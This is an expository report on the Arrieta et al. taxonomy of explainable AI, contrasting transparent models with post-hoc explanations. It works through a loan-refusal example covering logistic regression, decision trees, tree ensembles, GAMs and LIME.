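# Transparent models and post-hoc explanations: the Arrieta et al. taxonomy of explainable AI and its use in regulated decisions

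## What is the taxonomy, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that tries to make the results of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed the field and proposed a classification that many later authors use. It separates transparent models, which a person can understand as they stand, from models whose results people can understand only with the help of a separate method applied after training. These methods produce post-hoc explanations. The classification began as a way to sort research papers and has since appeared in arguments about what the law requires when a model helps to decide, for example, whether someone gets a loan.

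### Models, outputs and decisions

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns a description of a case into a prediction. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, write it as b(x) = ŷ, where x is the list of input features (the recorded facts about the case) and ŷ is the prediction. A learning algorithm produces b by fitting it to past cases with known outcomes, a step called training. The developers hold back some of the cases, run the trained model on them, and count how often its predictions match the known outcomes.

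Suppose a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of 30 thousand euros, two missed payments and three years at the same address. In the notation above, x = (30, 2, 3), the past cases are earlier borrowers, and the output is the estimated probability that this applicant would repay.

A complete account of how a model arrived at its number can still leave out why the lender refused a loan, because somebody at the lender has to decide which numbers lead to a loan. An estimate of 80% leads to a loan if the cut-off is 70% and to a refusal if it is 90%. If there is no fixed cut-off, a loan officer weighs the number along with the rest of the file. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes settings where a rule converts the output into an action and others where the output only informs a human decision-maker. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations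 of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, also separates the output from the decision, using the example of a rain forecast. One person reads the forecast as essentially no chance of rain and goes to the beach, while a meteorologist recognises an incoming cold front in the same model's coefficients and makes other plans.

Four kinds of model come up again and again in this literature.

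A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight that it learned in training, adds the results to a constant, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. For the applicant:

z = w₀ + w₁·30 + w₂·2 + w₃·3, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If p is the probability of repaying, income would probably have a positive weight and missed payments a negative one. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. The models' features include the number of late payments.

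A decision tree is a branching series of tests. The first might be whether the applicant has missed more than one payment, and the second, for those who have, whether income is under 40. The applicant meets both conditions and reaches a leaf (an end point of the tree) labelled "will not repay". We can read the path as the rule "if missed payments > 1 and income < 40, then predict no repayment". The applicant's three years at the same address don't affect the prediction.

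A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. The best-known kind is the random forest. *Annexe 2*, a table of techniques from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes it as an average over sometimes thousands of trees, each built from a random subset of the training data and features. Averaging is meant to improve accuracy by reducing overfitting, the tendency of single trees to pick up quirks of the training data and do worse on new cases. But the applicant follows a separate path through every tree, so no single path explains the result.

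A neural network processes the features in layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. After the first layer, no single weight corresponds to income, because the effect of income depends on the other features. In 2019, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues described such networks as having hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, the values set during training. The ICO rates the interpretability of logistic regression as good and that of random forests as possibly very low, and it treats neural networks as the epitome of the black box.

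### Where the division came from

The underlying complaint is that people affected by such systems often cannot find out how they work. Guidotti and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points between three large US credit bureaus. On a mortgage, that gap could cost tens of thousands of dollars. They conclude that the scoring systems either contain different, undisclosed biases or are highly arbitrary, and an outsider has no way to tell which. They also present an older case as evidence that automated discrimination doesn't require a black box. In the 1970s and 1980s, a London medical school screened applicants with a program that never received their ethnicity but still marked down ethnic minorities and women, using surnames and places of birth.

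Researchers answered the complaint by promising "interpretability". In 2016, Lipton observed that they routinely called their models interpretable without defining the term, and that those who did define it meant different things. He argued that people ask for interpretation when accuracy on test cases fails to capture what they care about. For example, a hiring algorithm should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but the last two are very hard to express as a quantity to maximise.

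Lipton then sorted the proposals into two groups: transparency, which concerns the question "how does the model work?", and post-hoc explanation, which concerns "what else can the model tell me?" If the model is a logistic regression, one could show the refused applicant how it works by writing out the weights and the sum. A post-hoc explanation might be a few past borrowers whom the model treats as similar, most of whom defaulted. That can be informative even if it reveals nothing about the calculation. Lipton compares this to how people explain their decisions all the time, although nobody can inspect the process in their brains and their stated reasons may have little to do with it.

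Lipton called the division useful for organising the field but "not absolute". Some post-hoc techniques try to work out what a model's parameters mean, which he had classed as an aim of transparency. Later users of the scheme have tended to omit this reservation, or to mention it and apply the division anyway. For example, Belle and Papantonis (2020) adapted the Barredo Arrieta classification for industry in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, with support from the British bank NatWest. They say the distinction between transparent and opaque models "is not binary", then follow the convention of treating regressions and single trees as transparent and random forests and deep networks as opaque.

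The US Department of Defense gave the field money and a name through its research agency, DARPA, which launched its explainable AI programme in May 2017. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page says the programme aims to produce more explainable models that keep a high level of accuracy, and to enable users to understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage the resulting systems. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha say that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations, and because the researchers were interested in the psychology of explanation. The explanations were meant for end users, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to follow up on a system's recommendation. Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth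 studied the psychology.

The programme had three strategies. "Interpretable models" meant techniques that learn a more structured or causal model from the start, which is the transparent side of Lipton's split. "Model induction" meant experimenting on a finished model from outside to infer an approximate, explainable one, which is clearly post-hoc. "Deep explanation" is harder to classify because it covered both changing a neural network's design or training to give it more explainable internal features and training a second network to generate explanations of the first. A programme that was shaping the field therefore already included a strategy that belonged to both categories.

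Guidotti and colleagues drew a related distinction in 2018, which is the most exact because it depends on what one starts with. In the first kind of problem, a black box already exists. The task is to find a procedure that takes the black box and a dataset and returns something a person can understand: a simpler model that imitates the black box everywhere, an explanation of one result, or a picture of how the black box behaves. In the second, which they call transparent box design, there is only a dataset, and the task is to learn from it a model that is comprehensible on its own. A lender that has used a random forest for years and now has to explain a refusal faces the first problem, while a lender that has yet to build its model can choose the second.

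### What the survey set out to do

Barredo Arrieta and his eleven co-authors, who worked at universities, research centres and companies in Spain and France, thus took the division from earlier work. They note that Guidotti's paper makes the same division, and they build on three levels of transparency that Lipton had proposed. Their contribution was to apply the division at scale, in a survey of about 400 publications. The literature was growing fast at the time. When they searched the Scopus database in December 2019, they found that interest in explaining AI models had begun to spread through the research community only in 2017.

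They arranged these publications in two classifications. The first covers all machine-learning models and divides them into those that are transparent and those that need post-hoc explanation. Six families of model count as transparent, including logistic regression and decision trees. The summary table marks post-hoc analysis as "not needed" for all six and "needed" for tree ensembles and neural networks. The second classification covers only deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and sorts explanation methods by criteria specific to these networks, such as whether a method works layer by layer. People outside computer science who cite the survey for the contrast between transparent models and post-hoc explanations need the first classification.

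Arrieta et al. had two groups of readers in mind. They wanted to give newcomers a reference work and to encourage professionals in other disciplines to "embrace the benefits of AI in their activity sectors" without prejudice about its lack of interpretability. They thought explainability was one of the main barriers to the practical use of AI, particularly in strictly regulated sectors such as banking and health, which had been slow to adopt the newest models and wary of putting their assets at risk. They also had a scientific concern, that researchers had come to care about little besides performance scores. But the survey is in part a case for adoption, and on that reading post-hoc methods would let a bank use a model it could not otherwise account for. A classification of methods can't establish whether they are adequate for that purpose.

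### An explanation for whom?

The survey's definition of explainable AI starts from DARPA's. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues object that DARPA's definition covers understanding and trust but omits other reasons for wanting an explanation, such as fairness or the search for causes. They turn to the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear or easy to understand. They point out that which details or reasons are suitable, and whether they make the matter clear, both depend on the audience. They therefore define an AI as explainable if, given an audience, it produces "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

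The first three words matter because how clear a model is depends on the audience. A data scientist at the lender can read the weights of a logistic regression. The refused applicant probably can't, and the authors accept that even this model may need post-hoc help for non-experts, mainly visualisation. This fits poorly with the "not needed" in their table. They cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time when the results were given as probabilities, and 46% of the time when they were given as natural frequencies, such as "3 out of 10 people". The information was the same in both cases, which suggests that how well an explanation works depends quite a lot on factors outside the model.

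The authors also match nine goals of explanation with the audiences that hold them, and list the papers on each goal. More than a hundred papers address informativeness, which mostly means extracting information about a model's inner relations. Fourteen address fairness, which the authors assign to regulators and to people affected by a model's decisions. Nine address trustworthiness, and one addresses privacy. Refused applicants were therefore among the listed audiences, but they hadn't been the main concern of the research.

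A definition of this kind is difficult to apply because it requires knowing whether a particular group of people understood the AI. Arrieta et al. concede that this is hard to measure objectively, and they leave general metrics for the quality of explanations as an open problem.

### Interpretable, explainable, transparent

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues complain that the literature uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and they want to distinguish the two. They define interpretability, which they also express as transparency, as a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer. A designer builds this into the model. They define explainability as active, covering any action or procedure meant to clarify what the model does internally, which can happen after the model is built.

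They don't quite keep to this. A few lines later, their glossary follows Guidotti and colleagues in defining interpretability as the ability to explain something, or to give its meaning, in words a person can follow. That definition includes explaining, which the term was supposed to exclude.

Other authors define the terms differently. For Broniatowski, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, and an interpretation conveys what the output means to someone with a purpose. In his example of a car's warning light, the explanation is that the car's internal programming detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. This nearly reverses the survey's usage, in which an account of the mechanism would come from an interpretable model. He also quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose usage is much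 closer to the survey's. For her, an interpretable model has constraints on its form that make it useful to someone or true to what is known about the subject, and an explainable model is a black box with a second, post-hoc model to explain it. *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human. This makes explainability a property that models have to different degrees, whereas the survey treats it as something one does.

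None of these usages is wrong, but switching between them will confuse readers, so this report uses fixed definitions. A transparent model is one that a given audience can understand without a separate explanation method. A model that needs such a method is what people usually call a black box. A post-hoc explanation is what the method produces when applied to a trained model. This report uses "interpretable" and "explainable" only where an author's choice of word matters.

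## What makes a model transparent?

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat transparency as a matter of degree, sorting model families by which of Lipton's three levels each can reach. A family counts as transparent if it can reach at least one level; otherwise, it needs post-hoc explanation. The classification therefore depends on how the levels are defined.

### Three levels

A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through all of it to reach its output. In practice, this mostly limits the model's size. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count a single-unit neural network as simulatable, but exclude rule systems with too many rules, however simple each rule is. Lipton says a person should be able to use the inputs and parameters to step through every calculation in reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human capacity keep the ambiguity within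 several orders of magnitude. According to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), there is no set protocol for measuring simulatability. Some researchers have compared people's estimates of a model's output with its true output, and others have used multiple-choice questions.

A model is *decomposable* if a person can understand each input, parameter and calculation separately, without extra tools. In a medical decision tree, one node might stand for all patients whose blood pressure is above a certain value. Because the requirement covers inputs, even a model with simple arithmetic is not decomposable if nobody can tell what its features stand for.

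The lowest level is *algorithmic transparency*. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it as the user's ability to understand how the model produces any given output from its input, and they require that mathematical analysis can fully explore the model. They nest the levels, so every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent.

Lipton used algorithmic transparency in a different sense, to describe the learning algorithm that produces a model. He applied simulatability to the whole model and decomposability to its parts. For a linear model, we know the shape of the error surface, which is how the error on the training cases varies with the model's weights. We can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even for datasets nobody has seen yet. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a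 deep neural network would work on a new problem.

The survey's definition concerns prediction, but its supporting example, taken from Lipton, concerns training. Arrieta et al. call a linear model transparent because users can understand its error surface, and deep networks opaque because users can't fully observe their error surfaces. Later writers interpret the term differently. Belle and Papantonis define it by how the model generates its output, *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) defines it by training, and *NEWRON* (2021), a paper on a new type of artificial neuron, includes both in its definition.

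Neither reading fits everything in the survey. If the term refers to prediction, it is hard to see why neural networks fail, because a trained network is a fixed sequence of sums and simple functions, and anyone who has the weights can compute its output exactly. If the term refers to training, the nesting no longer holds. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that finding the best decision tree is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Most tree-building methods since the 1980s have therefore been greedy, which means they choose one split at a time and never go back to fix a bad one. Nobody can tell from the resulting tree how far it falls short of the best one, so a greedy tree with five leaves is easy to simulate but lacks the sort of guarantee that Lipton had in mind.

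### The refused applicant's score

Suppose the lender's logistic regression has learned the following weights:

log-odds of repayment = −1 + 0.04 × income − 0.9 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of repaying divided by the probability of not repaying. For the applicant, x = (30, 2, 3), so the sum is:

−1 + 1.2 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −1.3

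p = 1 / (1 + e^1.3) ≈ 0.21

The cut-off is 0.5, so the lender refuses the loan.

This model has all three levels of transparency for anyone comfortable with logarithms. The sum fits on one line, and each term has a meaning. The two missed payments subtract 1.8 from the log-odds, which is more than the applicant's income adds. The formula also works for hypothetical cases. With no missed payments, the log-odds would be 0.5 and the probability about 0.62, and the applicant would get the loan.

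The weights are still easy to misread. Each missed payment lowers the log-odds by 0.9, but the effect on the probability varies. One fewer missed payment would raise the applicant's probability by 19 percentage points, from 0.21 to 0.40, and a clean record would raise it by another 22 points. Analysts often report such weights as odds ratios (here, each missed payment multiplies the odds by about 0.41). Barredo Arrieta and colleagues repeat a warning from the statistical literature that these ratios also reflect differences between people that the data doesn't record. Comparing them between groups, or between models that use different variables, is therefore risky.

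Now suppose the lender replaces the three features with 200 engineered ones, which its analysts compute from the raw records to improve prediction. One might be the logarithm of the ratio between two months' card balances, and another the number of missed payments divided by the age of the account. The model is still a weighted sum that a formula turns into a probability. At ten seconds per term, a clerk with a calculator could reproduce a score in about half an hour. But nobody can keep 200 terms in mind and reason about them as a whole, as the survey's version of simulatability requires.

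The model is no longer decomposable either, because few people could say what a weight of 0.31 on the logarithm of a balance ratio means. The missed payments now enter through several features at once, so no single weight gives their effect. Algorithmic transparency is the only one of the three levels left. The lender could multiply each feature by its weight and list the terms that lowered the score most, but that would be a feature attribution, which the survey classes as a post-hoc technique.

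A model's size and the obscurity of its features are separate problems. If all 200 features had plain meanings, the model would be decomposable but too large to simulate. By Lipton's test, a model with three meaningless features would be simulatable but not decomposable, since a person could do the arithmetic without being able to explain the parts. Arrieta et al. exclude this case only because they also require readable predictors for simulatability, their top level.

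### The six transparent families

Besides regressions and decision trees, the survey classifies four families of models as transparent. A k-nearest-neighbours model (k-NN) stores past cases and predicts the most common outcome among the k most similar ones. If k is five, and four of the five borrowers most like the applicant defaulted, the prediction is default. A rule learner produces if-then rules. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per input. The curve for years at the address might rise steeply at first and then level off, whereas in a logistic regression every curve is a straight line. A Bayesian model is usually a network whose links show which variables depend on which others, with probabilities attached. For example, losing a job might make both a low income and missed payments more likely.

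Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe how a model in each family moves down the levels as it grows:

| Family | Simulatable while | Only decomposable once | Only algorithmically transparent once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | people can read the predictors, and these hardly interact | there are too many predictors or interactions to take in together | people need mathematical tools to analyse them |
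| Decision trees | the tree is small and its features are easy to understand | the tree is too big to work through | it is bigger still and relates features in complex ways |
| k-NN | k is small, and the variables and similarity measure are simple | there are too many variables, or the measure is too complex, but people can study each separately | people can't break the measure down, or need statistical tools to cope with the variables |
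| Rule learners | the rules are few and short | readers have to take the rules in chunks | people need mathematical tools to inspect the rules |
| GAMs | the curves and any interactions stay within human grasp | the interactions are too complex to simulate | people need mathematical tools |
| Bayesian models | the audience directly understands the variables and how they relate | there are so many variables that readers must look at a few at a time | the relationships stay unclear even after this |

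The last column describes models that people can analyse only with mathematical or statistical tools. That is also true of neural networks, which the survey classifies as not transparent.

Assigning these levels takes some judgement, even within a family. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) gives each family one main level and puts k-NN at algorithmic transparency, although a k-NN model with three features and k = 3 is about as easy to follow as a small tree. Lipton points out that a tree's size can grow much faster than the work needed for one prediction. A balanced tree with about a thousand leaves requires only ten tests per applicant. A loan officer could trace any single refusal through it in a minute and still have no idea how the lender treats applicants in general.

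A tree can also be hard to read because it has the wrong form for the problem. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of two categories separated by the line y = x. In the loan case, the line could separate people who default because their debts exceed their income from those who don't. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so it can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase of small rules, such as "if income is under 20 and debt is over 20" and "if income is under 21 and debt is over 21". The predictions may be accurate, but a person who reads the rules learns about as much as they would from the weights of a neural network.

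The size of a decision tree depends partly on the algorithm that builds it, so someone who knows only that the lender uses a decision tree doesn't know how large it is. Rudin and colleagues report that, on one standard test dataset, the widely used CART algorithm produced a tree with 16 leaves that was right on 69% of the test cases. A newer algorithm that searches for the best balance between accuracy and size produced a tree with 9 leaves that was right on 73%.

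### Do transparent models need explaining?

The survey describes post-hoc explanation as "not needed" for transparent models, but makes an exception for lay readers of a logistic regression. *Explainable AI*, a survey by Gohel, Singh and Mohanty (2021), makes the same exception and classes logistic regression as transparent or as needing post-hoc explanation, depending on the audience.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, go further and argue that even experts need help with these models. They require an explanation to be a set of facts that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, with no fact that could be left out. The natural way to explain a decision tree's prediction is to read out the path, but the path often includes facts that the guarantee doesn't need.

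Suppose the lender's tree tests income first and missed payments second, and predicts default for anyone with more than one missed payment, whatever their income. The applicant's path is "income under 40, more than one missed payment". The path is correct, but income doesn't affect this applicant's prediction. An applicant who took low income as a reason for the refusal might find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again.

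Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show a published decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions in which a path tests five features, although two of them are enough to determine the prediction. They also cite a proof that, for any number of features, some trees have a path that tests all of them when one is enough. Ordered rule lists are worse because the conditions of the rule that fired may not guarantee the prediction. If some other feature had been different, an earlier rule could have fired instead. For such lists, deciding whether any change to the inputs would alter the prediction is NP-complete.

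Rudin and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They say interpretable models don't need SHAP or LIME, two popular post-hoc methods, because they already show which variables they use and how. I think the two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. A small tree shows its whole calculation, and no post-hoc method could describe it more accurately, but a reader may still be unable to extract the shortest sufficient reason for one result. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev themselves see a case for such models, since software can quickly compute exact reasons for a decision tree's results. Their standard is demanding, and a path with one unnecessary condition is hardly a black box. But the claim that interpretable models need no post-hoc explanation is too strong when a refused applicant wants to know what to change.

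### Where surveys disagree

Transparency can vary within a family of models. Two surveys disagree about support vector machines, for example, and each is right about some of them. Gohel and colleagues list them among the transparent methods and credit the whole group with all three levels of transparency, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say support vector machines have none. A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. In its simplest form, the boundary is a weighted sum of the features, and with the applicant's three features it would be as readable as the regression above. In other forms, the prediction depends on a similarity function and possibly thousands of stored cases.

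Sources also disagree about random forests. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* calls them inherently interpretable, along with linear regression and decision trees, while most other authors treat them as a standard example of a black box. Neural networks are also hard to classify. Belle and Papantonis note that a network without hidden layers could count as simulatable. With one output unit and the usual S-shaped function, such a network has the same formula as logistic regression. Rudin and colleagues count even some deep networks for images as interpretable, if their designers built them to compare parts of a new image with parts of known ones.

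### Tree ensembles that people can read

Arrieta et al. say that combining trees loses every property that makes a single tree transparent. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, most of whom work at the American bank Wells Fargo, show in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) that this is false for ensembles of shallow trees. They focus on gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time so that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

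Their method relies on the fact that such an ensemble is a long sum. Every leaf of every tree contributes a fixed number when a case meets the conditions on the path to that leaf. We can therefore sort the leaves by the features they test. All the leaves that test only missed payments add up to a single step-shaped curve for missed payments. All the leaves that test income and missed payments together add up to a grid, which one can draw as a heatmap. The ensemble then takes the form

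f(x) = μ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

where μ is a constant, each fⱼ is the curve for one feature and each fⱼₖ is the joint effect of a pair. If every tree has a single split, no leaf can test more than one feature, and the whole ensemble is a GAM. Trees with two levels of splits add pairs, and trees with three add triples. A further step moves whatever a single-feature curve can express out of the joint terms, because otherwise many different decompositions would give the same predictions. The result is exact: the curves and heatmaps produce the same output as the trees.

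Yang and colleagues tried this on the payment histories of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, using 18 features to predict default. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Ensembles with one split per tree scored 0.772, and the best deeper ones scored 0.776, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Depth mattered much more in their data on hourly bike rentals, where the prediction error fell from 0.662 with single splits to 0.413 with two levels and 0.395 with five.

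A model can be rewritten exactly and still be hard to read. For the Taiwanese data, the single-split ensemble came to about 18 curves, which a credit analyst could look through in an afternoon. With two levels of splits there were also about 93 pairs, and with three levels about 160 pairs and 265 triples. The researchers stopped at three levels because the calculations become impractical beyond that. They then required the predicted risk to rise with payment delays and pruned the weakest terms from a two-level model, which left 15 curves and 24 pairs, with an AUC of about 0.772.

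If the lender replaced the trees with the curves, every possible applicant would get the same prediction and the same decision. But the table would then class the model as a GAM, for which post-hoc analysis is "not needed". A defender of the survey could reply that the table is right to mark a post-hoc method as "needed" for the trees, because rewriting them as curves is itself such a method. Yang and colleagues do describe their algorithm as partly a post-hoc tool, but the table would still classify two models with identical predictions differently.

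In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite result. They call a class of models interpretable if a computer can generate explanations for it efficiently, and they prove that explaining an ensemble of many trees is intractable even when every tree is small. If the number of trees is small and fixed, most of the explanations they study become tractable, however deep the trees are. They therefore advise practitioners to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones.

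This is consistent with the Wells Fargo result for single-split trees. The hardness proofs apply to trees of some small fixed size, and on yes-or-no features a weighted vote of single-split trees is a linear model, which is easy to explain in several of the senses that Bassan and colleagues consider. For slightly deeper trees, the results are in tension because they rely on different meanings of "interpretable". A person can learn something from a heatmap even if a computer would take too long to find the smallest set of facts that guarantees a prediction.

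More surprisingly, the same paper finds that for single models, finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is easy for a linear model but NP-complete for a decision tree. Dividing the credit for a prediction among the features by Shapley values, a method from game theory, is easy for a tree and hard for a linear model, at least if the features are independent. Which of these two "transparent" families is easier to explain therefore depends on what one wants to know.

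### When inputs are correlated

GAMs may be the most attractive of the six families, since they can fit curved relationships and still let people plot the effect of each input. But the plots are less informative when inputs move together. Suppose that for every past borrower, the number of years at the address happened to equal a tenth of the income in thousands of euros, as it does for the applicant. The following three models would then agree on every case in the lender's records:

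- −1 + 0.04 × income + 0.1 × years − 0.9 × missed payments
- −1 + 0.05 × income − 0.9 × missed payments
- −1 + 0.5 × years − 0.9 × missed payments

All three models give the applicant log-odds of −1.3. The address has no effect in the second model, and income has none in the third. Past cases can't show which model is right. The choice still matters to an applicant who gets a raise of ten thousand euros and doesn't move house, because the log-odds would rise by 0.4, 0.5 or 0, depending on the model.

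Real data is rarely this neat, but strong correlations have a similar effect. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated data in which three inputs directly determined the outcome and a fourth was closely related to one of the three. They fitted GAMs built from small neural networks, first with the three true inputs and then with the related input in place of the one it resembled. The average errors were 0.528 and 0.539, a difference within about one standard deviation, but the two sets of curves gave different explanations of what drives the outcome. Other researchers had proposed a penalty that pushes the curves to be uncorrelated, but it didn't solve the problem in another test because the curves stayed dependent in a non-linear way.

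Ordinary regression weights have the same weakness. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

A GAM's curves describe the GAM accurately, but they mislead people who read them as a description of borrowers or who assume that no other weighting of income and address would fit the data as well. Zhang and colleagues accept that one stable model may be enough for automating a decision, but suggest showing experts several equally good models when the aim is to understand the data. They also ask researchers to be cautious about calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use.

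### Families and fitted models

I think transparency depends on the particular fitted model and its audience. The survey's table supports this. It lists model families, but its conditions concern how many variables a model has, how they interact and whether people understand them, which can't be checked until the model exists. Lipton had already concluded that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that large ones could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The survey is only partly consistent with this conclusion. It classes a regression with 200 obscure features as transparent at the lowest level, but excludes tree ensembles of any size.

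Rudin and colleagues offer an alternative that does without a list of families. They choose the constraints in Rudin's definition of an interpretable model to suit the domain, and build them into training. The training algorithm then looks for the model f that minimises

average error of f + C × interpretability penalty of f

where C sets how much accuracy the designer would give up for a more readable model. The penalty might count the leaves of a tree or the features in a regression. There can also be hard requirements, for example that a higher income never lowers the score. The choice of family is only one constraint among several. Nor is the smallest model always the best: for loans, they mention the option of several small models, one for the length of the credit history and another for past defaults, which a larger model then combines.

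This definition is slow to apply. A regulator can find out whether a lender uses logistic regression by asking one question, but has to examine the model to find out whether its constraints make it understandable, and to whom. The model family is still useful as a first guess, because a regression is much easier to keep readable than a neural network. The lender in the example would also have to state how many features the model has, what each one means, and whether the reader is a data scientist or the applicant.

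## How do post-hoc methods explain a model?

A lender that wants to keep its random forest has to explain a loan refusal with a post-hoc method. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list five kinds of model that need one: tree ensembles, support vector machines, and three kinds of neural network. These are ordinary multi-layer networks, convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns in small patches, and recurrent networks, which read a sequence such as a sentence step by step and carry information forward. Their table also lists the usual post-hoc methods. For a tree ensemble, these are imitating it with a simpler model or scoring its features.

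### Six types of explanation

The survey sorts the remedies into six types and describes them as common ways in which people explain things:

- A *text explanation* puts the model's behaviour into words or symbols. The lender might train a second system to write sentences such as "the refusal mainly reflects two missed payments".
- A *visual explanation* plots the behaviour, for example as a curve of the predicted probability against income, with the applicant's other features held fixed.
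- A *local explanation* covers only part of the range of possible inputs, such as borrowers who resemble the applicant.
- An *explanation by example* picks out cases that illustrate what the model has learned, such as a few similar borrowers who defaulted.
- An *explanation by simplification* is a new, less complex model that imitates the old one. The lender could invent thousands of applicants, let the forest label them, and train one small tree on the labels.
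- A *feature relevance* explanation scores each feature by its influence on the output. If the scores concern a single output, they are a feature attribution.

The survey also separates methods by how much access to the model they need. A *model-agnostic* method works with any model, because it only feeds in inputs and reads the outputs. A *model-specific* method uses the inner workings of one kind of model. Grad-CAM, for example, marks the regions of an image that mattered for a network's result, using the gradients in the last convolutional layer (how strongly the output reacts to small changes there). An auditor who can only send test applicants to the lender's system needs a model-agnostic method. The lender has the model and can often get a faster or more exact answer from a model-specific method.

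Explanations also differ in scope. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, call a method local if it explains individual predictions and global if it describes the model's expected behaviour over all the data. Permutation importance is a global method. To measure the importance of missed payments, a lender shuffles their values among past borrowers, so that each borrower gets someone else's number, and checks how much worse the model's predictions become. If they become much worse, the model's accuracy depends on this feature, but the lender can't use that result to explain a particular refusal to an applicant.

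Two methods that both score features can measure different things. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 features of pure noise, with so little data that it overfitted. Permutation importance, computed on new cases, rated every feature as irrelevant, which was correct in that none of them helped to predict anything. SHAP values, averaged over many cases, showed that the model still relied on some of them. A developer deciding which features to collect needs the permutation scores, while someone this model has refused would want to know what it relied on, even if that was noise.

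The survey's deep-learning classification has three main headings, taken from an earlier review: methods that explain how a network processes an input, methods that explain what information the network contains, and networks designed to be easier to interpret. Strictly speaking, networks in the third group aren't post-hoc explanations.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still be nearly linear around one case, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. LIME finds that line as follows:

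1. Describe the case x in terms that a person can follow. For a text, these might be the words it contains, and for an image, patches of similar pixels.
2. Create N variations z of the case by changing parts of it at random, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the black box f on every variation and record the output f(z).
4. Give each variation a weight that falls with its distance D from the case: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). The width σ determines how large the neighbourhood is.
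5. Choose at most K features and fit a linear model g to the recorded outputs, so that the weighted error Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² is as small as possible.

The weights of g are the explanation. In the general version, g can be any simple model, and LIME minimises the weighted error plus a penalty for complexity. Rudin and colleagues use a similar formula to train interpretable models, but they fit those models to what borrowers did, whereas LIME fits g to what the black box predicts near one borrower.

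The method is fast enough for everyday use. In 2016, a laptop took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 variations of the input. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to debug a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of the test cases, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test posts had the same pattern, so the test score couldn't reveal the problem.

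The user has to choose the width σ, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose we apply LIME to the lender's logistic regression, whose formula we already know. Very close to the applicant, an extra thousand euros of income raises the probability of repayment by about 0.67 percentage points. But the curve gets steeper at higher incomes, and the average gain between the applicant's income and the income that would secure the loan is about 0.88 points per thousand euros. The narrow estimate is the correct slope near the applicant, but it is unreliable for large changes. An applicant who extended it in a straight line would conclude that the loan requires an income of about 72 thousand euros, when the model requires 62.5 thousand.

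Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation can fail if the model curves sharply even near the case. They also note that the features used in an explanation may be too limited. For example, a list of image patches that are present or absent cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". They suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the variations and showing users the result.

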